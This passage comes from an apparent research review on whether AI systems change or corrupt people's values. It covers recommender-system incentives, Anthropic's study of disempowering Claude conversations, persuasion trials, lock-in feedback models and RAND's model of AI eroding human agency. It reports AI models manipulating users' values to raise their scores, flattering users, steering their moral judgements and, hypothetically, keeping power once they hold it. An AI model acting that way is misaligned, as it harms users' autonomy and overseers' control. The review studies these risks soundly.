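The same things happen to her in every row, so the verdict changes only with the choice of values. The moment-by-moment verdict also depends on how far ahead the system plans. Over two months, leaving her alone scores 20 and influencing her scores 19. Over a year, influencing her scores 169 and leaving her alone scores 120. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where one action permanently changes a person's values. If the change leads to a higher average score than any policy without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause it. Shortening the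 planning period doesn't solve the problem, because some influence, such as clickbait, raises the score immediately.

Another problem is that the 10 and the 15 come from different sets of values, so comparing them is like comparing marks from two examiners when one may be more generous. The example also leaves out how her new values would score a month in which the app left her alone. If that score were 20, both her old and her new values would favour leaving her alone, but the final-values row would still favour influence because it compares only 15 with 10.

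Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks over time roughly follow the moment-by-moment rule in practice. Chatbots trained on human ratings are closer to the final-values rule because raters judge a reply after it has affected them, which may help explain why chatbots flatter users.

Scoring by initial values protects the user in the example, but it also holds people to views they might outgrow. A therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences at the first session might keep encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought he arrived with, and such feedback could lead to value lock-in. The rule also doesn't reliably prevent influence. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial values will push him into that life, and his values will then change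 so that he wishes it hadn't.

Another option is to score by the values a person would have had without the system. If the app's user would otherwise have kept her values, this gives the same result as scoring by her initial values. If she would have drifted away from her friends anyway, it doesn't attribute that change to the app. However, this method doesn't allow for AI systems that improve people's values, and it treats the values people would otherwise have had as good enough. It will also become harder to apply, because a child who grows up with AI tutors and companions has no values formed without AI for a reviewer to refer to.

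The most cautious proposal from Carroll and colleagues allows influence only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of values the person could come to have. Drawing the user away from her friends fails this test because, under one set of values, it scores 4 and doing nothing scores 10. Since a lower score under any one set of values is enough to rule out an influence, in many situations the system could do nothing at all.

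Two cases from Carroll and colleagues show why no formula of this kind is enough. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, but if a system shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Diana doesn't want her AI trainer to bother her, but if it nudges her into exercising, she will be glad and want more nudges. Carroll and colleagues give both cases the same numbers. Beforehand, doing nothing scores 10 and influence scores −100; afterwards, doing nothing scores −100 and influence scores 100. Most people would probably leave Bob alone and might well nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only these numbers gives the same answer for both.

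A reviewer therefore can't identify corruption from how much someone approves before and after the change, because those scores omit facts she needs. For example, Diana may have set up the nudges herself on a better day, while Bob may have had no idea what the videos would do to him. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express what people want to happen to their own preferences, and suggest adding one.

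### Process, endorsement and outcome

A reviewer could ask how a change in a person's values came about, whether the person later endorses it, or whether the new values are worse than the old.

The companion app does badly on process. Its user chose it and could have stopped at any time, but nobody told her that her friendships might come to matter less to her, and the company kept adjusting the app to make her stay. That is worse than Finley's case, though milder than Elsa's. Suppose the company reforms. It sends her a monthly chart of the hours she spends with friends and offers to shorten her sessions, but she reads the chart and carries on. She knows what is happening and can stop it, so the change is legitimate by Ammann's standard, although she loses the same friends. Some people will accept that result, but anyone who believes that friendship is part of a good life will think the standard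 fails to account for the harm of losing them.

If later endorsement is the test, the app passes because its user is content. So does Elsa's cult, whose members sincerely love jazz. A reviewer can make the test stricter by asking the user again after she has learned how the company tuned the app, or after she has gone several months without it. (A study of conversations with the chatbot Claude used a related standard, whether people's value judgements were authentically their own.) The stricter test should catch changes she would reject if she knew their cause, but she would still be judging by her new values. Regret is therefore good evidence that something went wrong, but contentment is only weak evidence against it.

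An outcome test directly addresses what worries people about the app. By this test, the app is corrupting if caring less about one's friends is a change for the worse. The test fails when reviewers disagree about what counts as worse, as they might over a decline in loyalty to family, because more data about the users won't settle the disagreement.

Of these tests, only the process test is much use in a taxonomy meant to avoid taking sides on ethics. It isn't perfectly neutral, because some religious communities prize obedience above self-direction, and their members may see no harm in a change that a person could not have stopped. Still, people who disagree about God, family and friendship can often agree on whether a company hid what its product was doing and whether users had a practical way to stop it. An entry might cover AI systems that change what people hold important while concealing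 the change, making it hard to slow or stop, or cutting people off from experiences that could lead them to reconsider. Children would need a separate rule, since adults properly direct much of their moral education. Later regret could count as supporting evidence, and a reviewer could record any other change as value drift without judging whether it was good or bad.

This solution fits the dependence and manipulation views better than it fits Wei Dai's. He fears persuasive but mistaken moral arguments. A user who asks an AI for moral advice and gets such an argument knows what she is reading, can stop at any time, and may endorse her new values for the rest of her life. The change counts as corruption only if her new values are judged worse than her old ones, so a taxonomy that includes such cases has to judge which values are better.

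## Whether AI use is changing people's values

To show that AI use changes people's values, researchers would have to measure the values themselves, randomly assign people to use the AI system or not, and survey them again months later. They have done each of these, but apparently never all three in one study. A finding about attitudes, or about the ten minutes after a conversation, is therefore easy to mistake for a finding about values.

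### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, is observational. It analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines values much as Schwartz does, and describes people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

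Ruth and her wood can illustrate the definitions, since the study's example is about clearing a forest. An assistant would distort Ruth's view of reality if it convinced her that the wood was worthless scrub. It would distort her value judgement if it pressed her into agreeing that housing should come before nature when she doesn't think so. It would distort her action if it wrote a letter to the council that didn't express her position, and she sent it. In each case her values stay the same, and the distortion is judged against them. If her values had changed, and she now judged and acted by the new ones, it would be hard to say what had been distorted.

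Transcripts rarely reveal what a user values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured a conversation's potential to lead to distortion. For value judgements, this potential depends on how far the user hands moral questions over to Claude. It is rated mild if the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion, moderate if they regularly let it decide who is right, and severe if they systematically leave moral judgement to it. In one group of severe cases, users asked over dozens of messages whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave, without asking what they wanted from a relationship.

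Language models read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total, from "none" to "severe". On 50 conversations that people also rated, the larger model's ratings matched theirs exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. In a separate test, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that showed moderate or severe signs of trouble.

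Anthropic published the severe rates in its summary of the study. The table converts them into numbers of conversations.

| Severe potential for | Rate | In the sample | In every 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1,153 | about 76,900 |
| Distorted value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | about 714 | about 47,600 |
| Distorted action | 1 in 6,000 | about 250 | about 16,700 |

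The count of 714 severe cases is uncertain. The model rated roughly 7,200 other conversations as having moderate potential for distorted value judgement. If it also wrongly rated one moderate conversation as severe for every twenty it rated moderate, those errors would make up about half of the severe cases. Severe cases wrongly rated as moderate would make the count too low. The figures also count conversations rather than people, and one troubled user can have many conversations in a week.

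More importantly, the figure of 47,600 includes conversations with this potential whether or not they changed anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user returning to say she regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but found none for value judgements.

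That null result is weak evidence of safety, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Their method can detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation, so it misses users who remain content with the judgement. They also couldn't find a clear example of this kind of harm to test their detector on. A high rate of potential distortion is also weak evidence of actual damage, because people have always asked friends and priests whether they were in the wrong, and many kept their own values.

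The study would probably miss the companion app. Its users talk about their day and rarely ask for a moral verdict, so a rater looking for delegated judgement would mark most of these conversations "none". Some might be counted under attachment, one of four conditions that the study treats as making distortion more likely. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Potential distortion of all kinds was most common on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

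Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June. Personal subjects became more common, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics doesn't fully explain the rise. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Users may also have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations as the models made fewer simple mistakes, which would leave a larger share of troubling ones in the sample.

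For each of the three kinds of distortion, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained a model only to please its users might therefore encourage conversations that put their judgement at risk. Sharma and colleagues tested a milder version of this concern on 360 invented prompts, using a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

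### Persuasion over months

Randomised experiments can show what caused a change, and the best of them now follow people for most of a year. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

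The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans. In September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations, 2,782 of the participants rated the same proposals again. For these participants, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So one conversation of about 14 minutes could still affect people's ratings months later, but the AI systems' effect was only about a seventh of its original size. The researchers preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, which makes the small remaining effect somewhat less certain.

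The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. When the researchers offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave. If the AI system had made people value generosity more, some of the effect would probably have lasted, though a £1 bonus is a crude test of generosity.

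The way the AI systems persuaded people also suggests that people's values did not change. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. This looks like a change in what people believed about each policy, much as the drainage engineer could change Ruth's attitude without changing her values. It is still worrying because the claims could be false.

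In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied morality more directly, in a much smaller experiment. They asked 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong to rate eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 to 9. After each rating, the participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. The chatbot tried to change the rating for four of the wrongs, and for the other four it chatted about unrelated topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

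The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 people who answered again after two weeks, the average rating in the leniency cases fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. In the strictness cases, which involved only 26 people, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings after the neutral chats hardly changed. According to the abstract, the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the two later ratings was not statistically significant.

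People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, so a more moderate rating tends to follow an unusually high or low one. In this study's design, that would look like successful persuasion. The neutral chats are a poor check on this because their ratings averaged close to the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. Even so, the word "values" in the title is broader than what the study measured. A participant may judge the manager less harshly because the chatbot suggested an excuse, while still caring about fairness as much as before. The chatbot also had an inconsistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved, which one wouldn't expect if it had changed a principle behind many judgements.

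### A change in values that lasted minutes

These experiments, like those of Akbulut and colleagues on manipulation, were designed to move people in a chosen direction. In ordinary use, a chatbot often just helps someone think. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) used a version of Schwartz's questionnaire to test whether this kind of help can also affect values.

The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, each of which set a person's own interests against obligations to others. In one, a person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Participants wrote advice for the person in each dilemma, then answered a different third of the questionnaire each time. For the second dilemma only, 150 participants wrote their advice after discussing it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.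 The researchers instructed the chatbots to help with the reasoning without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 instead read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The questionnaire describes people with various aims, and participants rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. Someone who gives every description a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives every description a 3, so the researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their answers. They then compared two groups of values, personal focus and social focus. Personal focus combines openness to change with self-enhancement, which covers success and power. Social focus combines the conservation of order and tradition with concern for other people's welfare, including the benevolence towards friends that the companion app might weaken.

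All three chatbots moved people towards personal focus, by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the written summary did. Each part had seven questions on personal focus, three of them on self-enhancement. Someone who raised two of those three answers by one step and changed nothing else would move by 2/7, or 0.29 points, and someone who raised all three would move by 0.43. The change is modest, but the chatbots had been instructed not to take sides.

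The shift also disappeared quickly. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference from the control group was close to zero. The whole session usually took less than half an hour, so the shift had faded within minutes. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a conversation makes certain values more active during a decision without changing how the person ranks their values in general. With 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small lasting effect, but probably not a large one.

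Deliberate attempts to change a value can have effects that last for weeks. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute intervention, conducted without a chatbot, whose effect on people's reported values was still detectable four weeks later. Nobody seems to have tried a comparable intervention with a chatbot and measured values after a month.

### Companions

Companion apps are a more natural place to look for lasting change, because people use them every day. Trials so far have measured loneliness, well-being and dependence. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks reported better emotional and general well-being than students without it. The review also describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger,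 and more than watching YouTube or journaling.

Other trials found less benefit, or none. In one study that the review describes, daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person whom the participant had met briefly beforehand. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, one led by Kirk and the other by Lennart Luettgau, on the psychological effects of sustained contact with AI. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

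In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned participants to chat daily with Replika or play word games for three weeks, and asked about their social health and relationships with other people. On average, the chatbot made no significant difference to either. Participants who saw it as more human-like reported more influence on their relationships, but this may reflect existing differences between participants, since how human-like it seemed was not randomly assigned.

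In a four-week trial with 981 people, published in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites this finding as a reason for concern. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants could choose how long to use them. So heavy use may have made people withdraw from others, or lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more.

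None of these outcomes measures how much a person values her friends, and loneliness can be a misleading proxy for it. A woman may feel less lonely because the app comforts her between visits from friends, or because she no longer minds that they don't visit. A trial that measured only loneliness would record the same improvement in both cases. The longest of these trials also covered only about 42 evenings, while the companion app's users changed over several hundred.

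### Feeds

Experiments on recommendation feeds have involved far more people, but most are about politics. During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics run experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Andrew Guess and colleagues showed some users the newest posts first for three months, instead of posts chosen by the algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. At the end, they were as polarised as users who kept the algorithmic feed, and knew as much about politics. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes.

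These null results should be taken seriously because they come from tens of thousands of people in their normal surroundings, but they are limited as evidence about values. The participants had already used the platforms for years, and three months without the algorithm might not undo its earlier effects. Meta had also changed its feeds around the election to reduce misinformation, so the comparison was not with an ordinary feed.

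Later experiments have produced mixed results. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported that slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube had little effect on the opinions of nearly 9,000 people, although exposure was brief. The same year, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that moving hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days changed their feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Those feelings became warmer when people saw fewer such posts and colder when they saw more.

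Germain Gauthier and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the null results of 2020. In 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithm's feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on some issues, but people who switched away from it did not move back by a comparable amount. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after it was turned off. So an experiment that only removes an algorithm can miss a change the algorithm caused. This is the clearest evidence that a feed's effects can outlast it, but the effects were on political opinions. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt about the other party.

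### Writing assistants

An AI writing assistant might also influence people's views through the text it suggests. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people who wrote about social media with an assistant biased towards one side favoured that side in their writing, and then in the opinions they reported. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar effects on attitudes to societal issues in a study published in 2026. Teng and colleagues note that warning people about the bias in that study did not protect them.

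This could affect people's values too, if they infer those values partly from what they have written. But these experiments measured attitudes to particular issues, soon after participants had finished writing.

AI assistants can also make people's writing more alike. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that an assistant's suggestions made essays by Indian participants more like those of Americans. Rahman and colleagues cite another experiment in which people's stories resembled one another more when they were written with ideas from AI. A uniform style may hide writers' values without changing them. For example, an Indian woman might accept a suggested phrase about a festival but celebrate it as before. This uniformity could matter more for readers, who would see fewer signs that other people have different priorities.

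The evidence that AI use makes people more alike is mixed. In Rahman and colleagues' own experiment, participants' advice kept words and ideas from their conversations with the chatbots, but neither their advice nor their values became detectably more similar from person to person. Participants shifted in the same direction from different starting points, so they stayed about as far apart as before.

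### From exposure to lasting change

The table sorts the main results by what the researchers measured and how long they followed it.

| Evidence | What it measured | Last measurement | Exposure decided by chance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy | Attitudes | 5 to 10 months later | Yes | 12.9 points at first, 1.9 at the end |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | Donations | About 4.5 months later | Yes | Large at first, then undetectable |
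| Feed experiments of 2020 | Political attitudes | After 3 months of a changed feed | Yes | No detectable effect |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Social health and relationships | After 3 weeks of use | Yes | No significant average effect |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgements of particular wrongs | 2 weeks later | Yes, by comparing each person's own ratings | Shift still present |
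| Sharma and colleagues | Signs of delegated moral judgement | Within one conversation | No | Severe potential in 1 in 2,100; no confirmed distortion |
| Rahman and colleagues | Priorities among values | One task later | Yes | Shift at first, then close to zero |

Experiments have firmly established that a conversation with an AI system can change an attitude, and that a small part of the change can last for months. There is weaker evidence that such a conversation can change someone's moral judgment of a particular act for two weeks. In the only experiment here that measured how people prioritize their values, chatbots shifted those priorities for a matter of minutes. No study in the table shows that a chatbot, companion or feed changed what people valued months later.

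These studies also don't show that AI use leaves values unchanged. The experiment that measured values involved only one conversation per person, and the trials of daily use didn't measure values. If Bardi and Goodwin are right that lasting change usually needs repeated influence in the same direction, a single conversation is unlikely to produce it. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects they found.

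Temporary shifts in values could matter even if they never accumulate. Someone who asks a chatbot about every difficult choice would make each one while her priorities were slightly more self-interested, even if they returned to normal by the evening. She might take a job in another city, skip a visit to her sister and let a friendship lapse without any lasting change in her values. Living that way might later change them. There is some evidence for the temporary shifts, and a psychological theory supports the idea that living this way could change a person's values, but nobody has followed a group of users to see whether one leads to the other.

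## Whether gradual value change can become irreversible

The argument for rating value corruption as catastrophic requires the damage to last only until people have made choices that nobody can undo. If a society stopped caring about animals for forty years and then recovered, the animals alive in those years would have suffered, but a later generation could still reform the farms. However, if the society had spent those years handing control of its laws to machines that nobody could alter, it could not take back that control after its values recovered.

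### What people would have to lose

A society can return to a value it has abandoned if some people still live by it, others can learn what living by it was like, and enough of them are able and willing to reconsider. Losing one of these conditions rarely makes the change permanent. Hebrew had no everyday speakers for well over a thousand years, but people revived it from books and prayers because they wanted to speak it.

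The wish to reconsider is probably the hardest to replace, because value change can remove it directly, as it did for the companion app's contented user. But a whole society would be stuck like this only if nearly everyone lost the wish and their children grew up without it.

Whether a change in values can be reversed also depends on whether people can act on second thoughts. The speculative paper *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI systems with the values of 2026 come to dominate government. By 2050 people have realised that these values left something out, such as the interests of digital minds, but they can no longer change the systems, so government still follows the old values.

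*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people now have over important decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will avoid losing that influence permanently. A country might score 0.3 today and be very likely to recover, while another scores 0.8 but is about to dismantle its last means of changing course. A risk register needs to record both how far values have changed and how likely the change is to become permanent, since a small change may be harder to reverse than a large one.

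### Models that learn from people they have influenced

Language models learn from what people write and from how people rate the models' replies. If earlier models have influenced those people, the next model learns partly from that influence and then influences people in turn.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) explain in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that engineers can't break this loop just by cleaning their data. They distinguish it from model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on machine-written text. A developer can prevent model collapse by filtering out such text, keeping archives from before AI, or paying people to write something new. But text that people write themselves may still reflect values changed by AI. For example, a woman who has spent three years with a companion app may care less about her friends, and her writing may show it.

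A simple example shows how far the loop could move people. Suppose people rate the importance of friendship at 60 out of 100, and AI models' replies reflect a rating of 30. In each round, the models close a fraction *a* of the gap and people close a fraction *b*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.02, the first round takes the models from 30 to 33 and people from 60 to 59.4. The ratings converge over time. Since people move *b* points for every *a* points the models move, they end up *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the way to the models' starting rating.

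| Models move (*a*) | People move (*b*) | Share of the gap people cross | Where both settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | One sixth | 55 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | One half | 45 |
| 0 | 0.02 | All of it | 30 |

Models that learn quickly from people therefore change people's values less. In the last row, the developer has fixed the models' values, so only people's values change. But once models that learn have settled at 55, they no longer reflect either starting point, and nobody could tell from them that people used to be at 60.

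These numbers are invented, and the illustration omits rival models, disagreement among people, generational change and new experience. Of these, new experience makes the largest difference. Suppose that illness, grief and good company keep reminding people why friends matter, and move them 0.5% of the way back towards 60 in each round. In the first case, people fall to about 55.6 after 28 rounds and then start to recover. They eventually return to 60 and bring the models with them, but getting halfway back takes about 175 more rounds. If the models' values are fixed, people settle at 36 and stay there as long as they keep using the models.

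This loop produces permanent change only if nothing outside it draws people back toward their earlier values, or if the models never change. Otherwise, the damage happens quickly but can be slowly reversed.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in July 2026, studies how AI assistants might weaken the influence of experience on people's values. The researchers simulate 1,000 users with one assistant each. They represent a person's values as a point in a 60-dimensional space and assume that some point in that space best suits current conditions. Users experiment a little at random, drift towards their neighbours' average and learn from the conditions around them. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user back towards it.

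When conditions change at a steady speed, a user's values trail behind them by (*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*) times that speed, where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of her, and *w* is how fast she learns from the world. At the paper's default settings (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05), the gap is 40 times the speed. It would be 20 times without the assistant's pull and 120 times with a pull of 0.5.

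The researchers also tested a large, sudden change in conditions. Users whose assistants pulled on them weakly recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly stayed badly adapted and kept using the assistants. In the model, people trust an assistant that matches their own values, even if those values no longer suit the world. The researchers call this a "trust trap", and flattery makes it worse by hiding from users how outdated the assistant's picture of them has become.

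The researchers prove that, in the basic model, the effects of any single shock fade as long as people keep learning from the world. But the proof also implies that a bad state can be stable. Take two communities whose circumstances suit opposite values, +1 and −1. If each is influenced by the other as strongly as it learns from its own circumstances, they settle at +1/3 and −1/3, which suits neither. Assistants that all follow one developer's principles can cause a similar convergence even if the communities never meet.

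The paper warns that societies would find such a state hard to escape. In its equations, however, the communities would move apart again if their influence on each other weakened, because each still learns from its own circumstances.

Two extensions of the model are more worrying. In one, assistants also supply part of what users know about the world. If they supplied nine tenths of it, users at the default settings would trail about twelve times as far behind, and if they supplied all of it, the gap would grow without limit. This is the clearest way in the model for people to lose the capacity to reconsider. In the other extension, institutions follow the public's values. If institutions adapt as fast as people learn, social conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would, or a third with the default assistants.

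The model gives every user an identical assistant, and nobody in it is born or dies. It also defines the right values as those that suit current conditions. The researchers acknowledge that in a country sliding into cruelty, assistants that held people to their older values would do badly by this measure but might help a great deal. The model is therefore better evidence about how assistants could preserve values, good or bad, than about how they could corrupt them. In a corrupted society, the most dangerous assistants would be those that had already learned its new values.

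### Opinions that return as evidence

People may also get stuck in a belief because they mistake their own opinions for independent evidence. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and model how it could happen. For example, 100 people might repeatedly measure the height of a church tower, with small random errors, and tell a chatbot their estimates. The chatbot combines these and reports the result. Each person treats the report as new evidence, although her own estimate is already in it. She becomes more confident than her measurements justify and tells the chatbot how confident she is, which makes its next report more confident too.

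Whether the group finds the right height depends on how much the people and the chatbot trust each other. Let *λ*₁ be the weight the chatbot gives each person's report, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives the chatbot's, where 1 means as much as one's own. With *N* − 1 people and one chatbot, the group becomes certain of a wrong height if (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is greater than 1, and otherwise finds the right one. For 100 people, setting both weights to 0.2 gives 4, which is above the threshold, and setting both to 0.05 gives 0.25, which is below it. Above the threshold, more measurements don't help, because the group counts the same evidence repeatedly and its confidence grows faster than its evidence.

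Large groups cross this threshold easily, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure how much friendship ought to matter the way they can measure a tower's height. Experience, such as how it feels when a friend moves away, may be the closest thing to a measurement. Repeated counting could outweigh such experience too, but the mathematics doesn't prove that it would.

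Qiu and colleagues studied something closer to values by simulating 100 agents with a small language model. The agents held opinions on contested subjects, such as whether population decline would be good for the young, and consulted a supposed expert whose views came from their own. On all four subjects, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This convergence may reflect how language models behave rather than how people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments and revised their opinions. The models changed position more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

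The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and two families of ChatGPT models, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over time, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. At three dates when a newer version replaced an older one, the trend in variety turned downwards, as would be expected if there were a feedback loop. In a further check on the most active users, the results on all six measures were also in the direction expected from a feedback loop, but only two were statistically significant.

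Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't sure why the drops occurred. Even if new versions caused them, people may raise fewer moral subjects with a chatbot because they have learned what it is useful for, rather than because they have fewer values.

### Who can still decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) examine who can settle a decision rather than what people value. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups choose. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a choice if its members agree, and it is minimal if it needs every member to do so.

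Suppose the council that may clear Ruth's wood has a planning committee of five, which decides by majority. Any three councillors form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If AI systems replaced two of the councillors, only one of the ten would still be all human. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the number, size and make-up of such coalitions over time. People can lose power because fewer of them take part, because AI systems join the group, or because they no longer control the agenda. For example, all five councillors could keep their seats while an AI system drew up the list of sites and left out the old goods yard.

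In the model's end state, one minimal coalition decides everything. This alone doesn't make the loss irreversible, since an absolute monarch also fits the description and people have overthrown monarchs. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives other reasons why the loss could be hard to reverse. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from every institution would be costly and complicated.

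An economic model summarised by MIT makes the loss of skills more plausible. In the model, people put less effort into learning when AI gives them very accurate answers, and the stock of general knowledge that their learning maintained can pass a tipping point.

Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, and to keep the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation they would need. A council might, for example, handle one planning application a year without its software. This advice is sensible, and organisations could follow it without first agreeing about values. But it tests only whether people could take decisions back. A town could keep all of its agency, which Boudreaux describes as what "lets us set and pursue every other value", and still stop valuing something it once cared about, such as its choir.

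### The case for recovery

People have undone large moral changes before. In the early twentieth century, many educated people in Europe and America thought it respectable to sterilise those they considered unfit, and several democracies did so by law. Most of their grandchildren were appalled by this. In West Germany, people who had gone to school under the Nazis raised children who largely rejected what their parents had been taught.

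These recoveries had help that might not exist after a worldwide change. Foreign armies defeated and occupied Germany, and many Germans remembered other values or had fled to places that held them. Historical cases are also a biased sample, because people who inherit a lasting change tend to see it as progress. Gentlemen once valued honour enough to die for it in duels, and hardly anyone today wants that value back. We are probably right about duels, but people would feel much the same about a real loss if they no longer understood what had been lost.

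A second reason for optimism is that many companies supply AI. If their models influenced people in different directions, the effects might partly cancel out, and people could compare one model with another. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno treat convergence as avoidable, and say it depends on factors such as how few companies dominate, how similar their models' answers are, and how often people act on those answers. But having several companies doesn't guarantee variety. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shifted people's priorities in closely similar directions, though only briefly.

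Personalised models might preserve more variety. In simulations in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), a measure of variety in people's language fell from about 0.175 to 0.057 when they shared one model, but only to 0.171 when each had a fully personalised one. Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their formula, however, one person alone with a chatbot gets stuck only if *λ*₁*λ*₂ exceeds 1, which requires far more trust than it takes for a group of 100 to get stuck. Personalised models may therefore be safer for a society's variety, even if some users get stuck.

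People can also stop using a product, but its effects may persist. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment in which students did creative tasks with or without ChatGPT for five days. After losing access, those who had used it were no more creative than before, but their ideas remained unusually alike, even 30 days later. The study included only 61 students and measured ideas rather than values.

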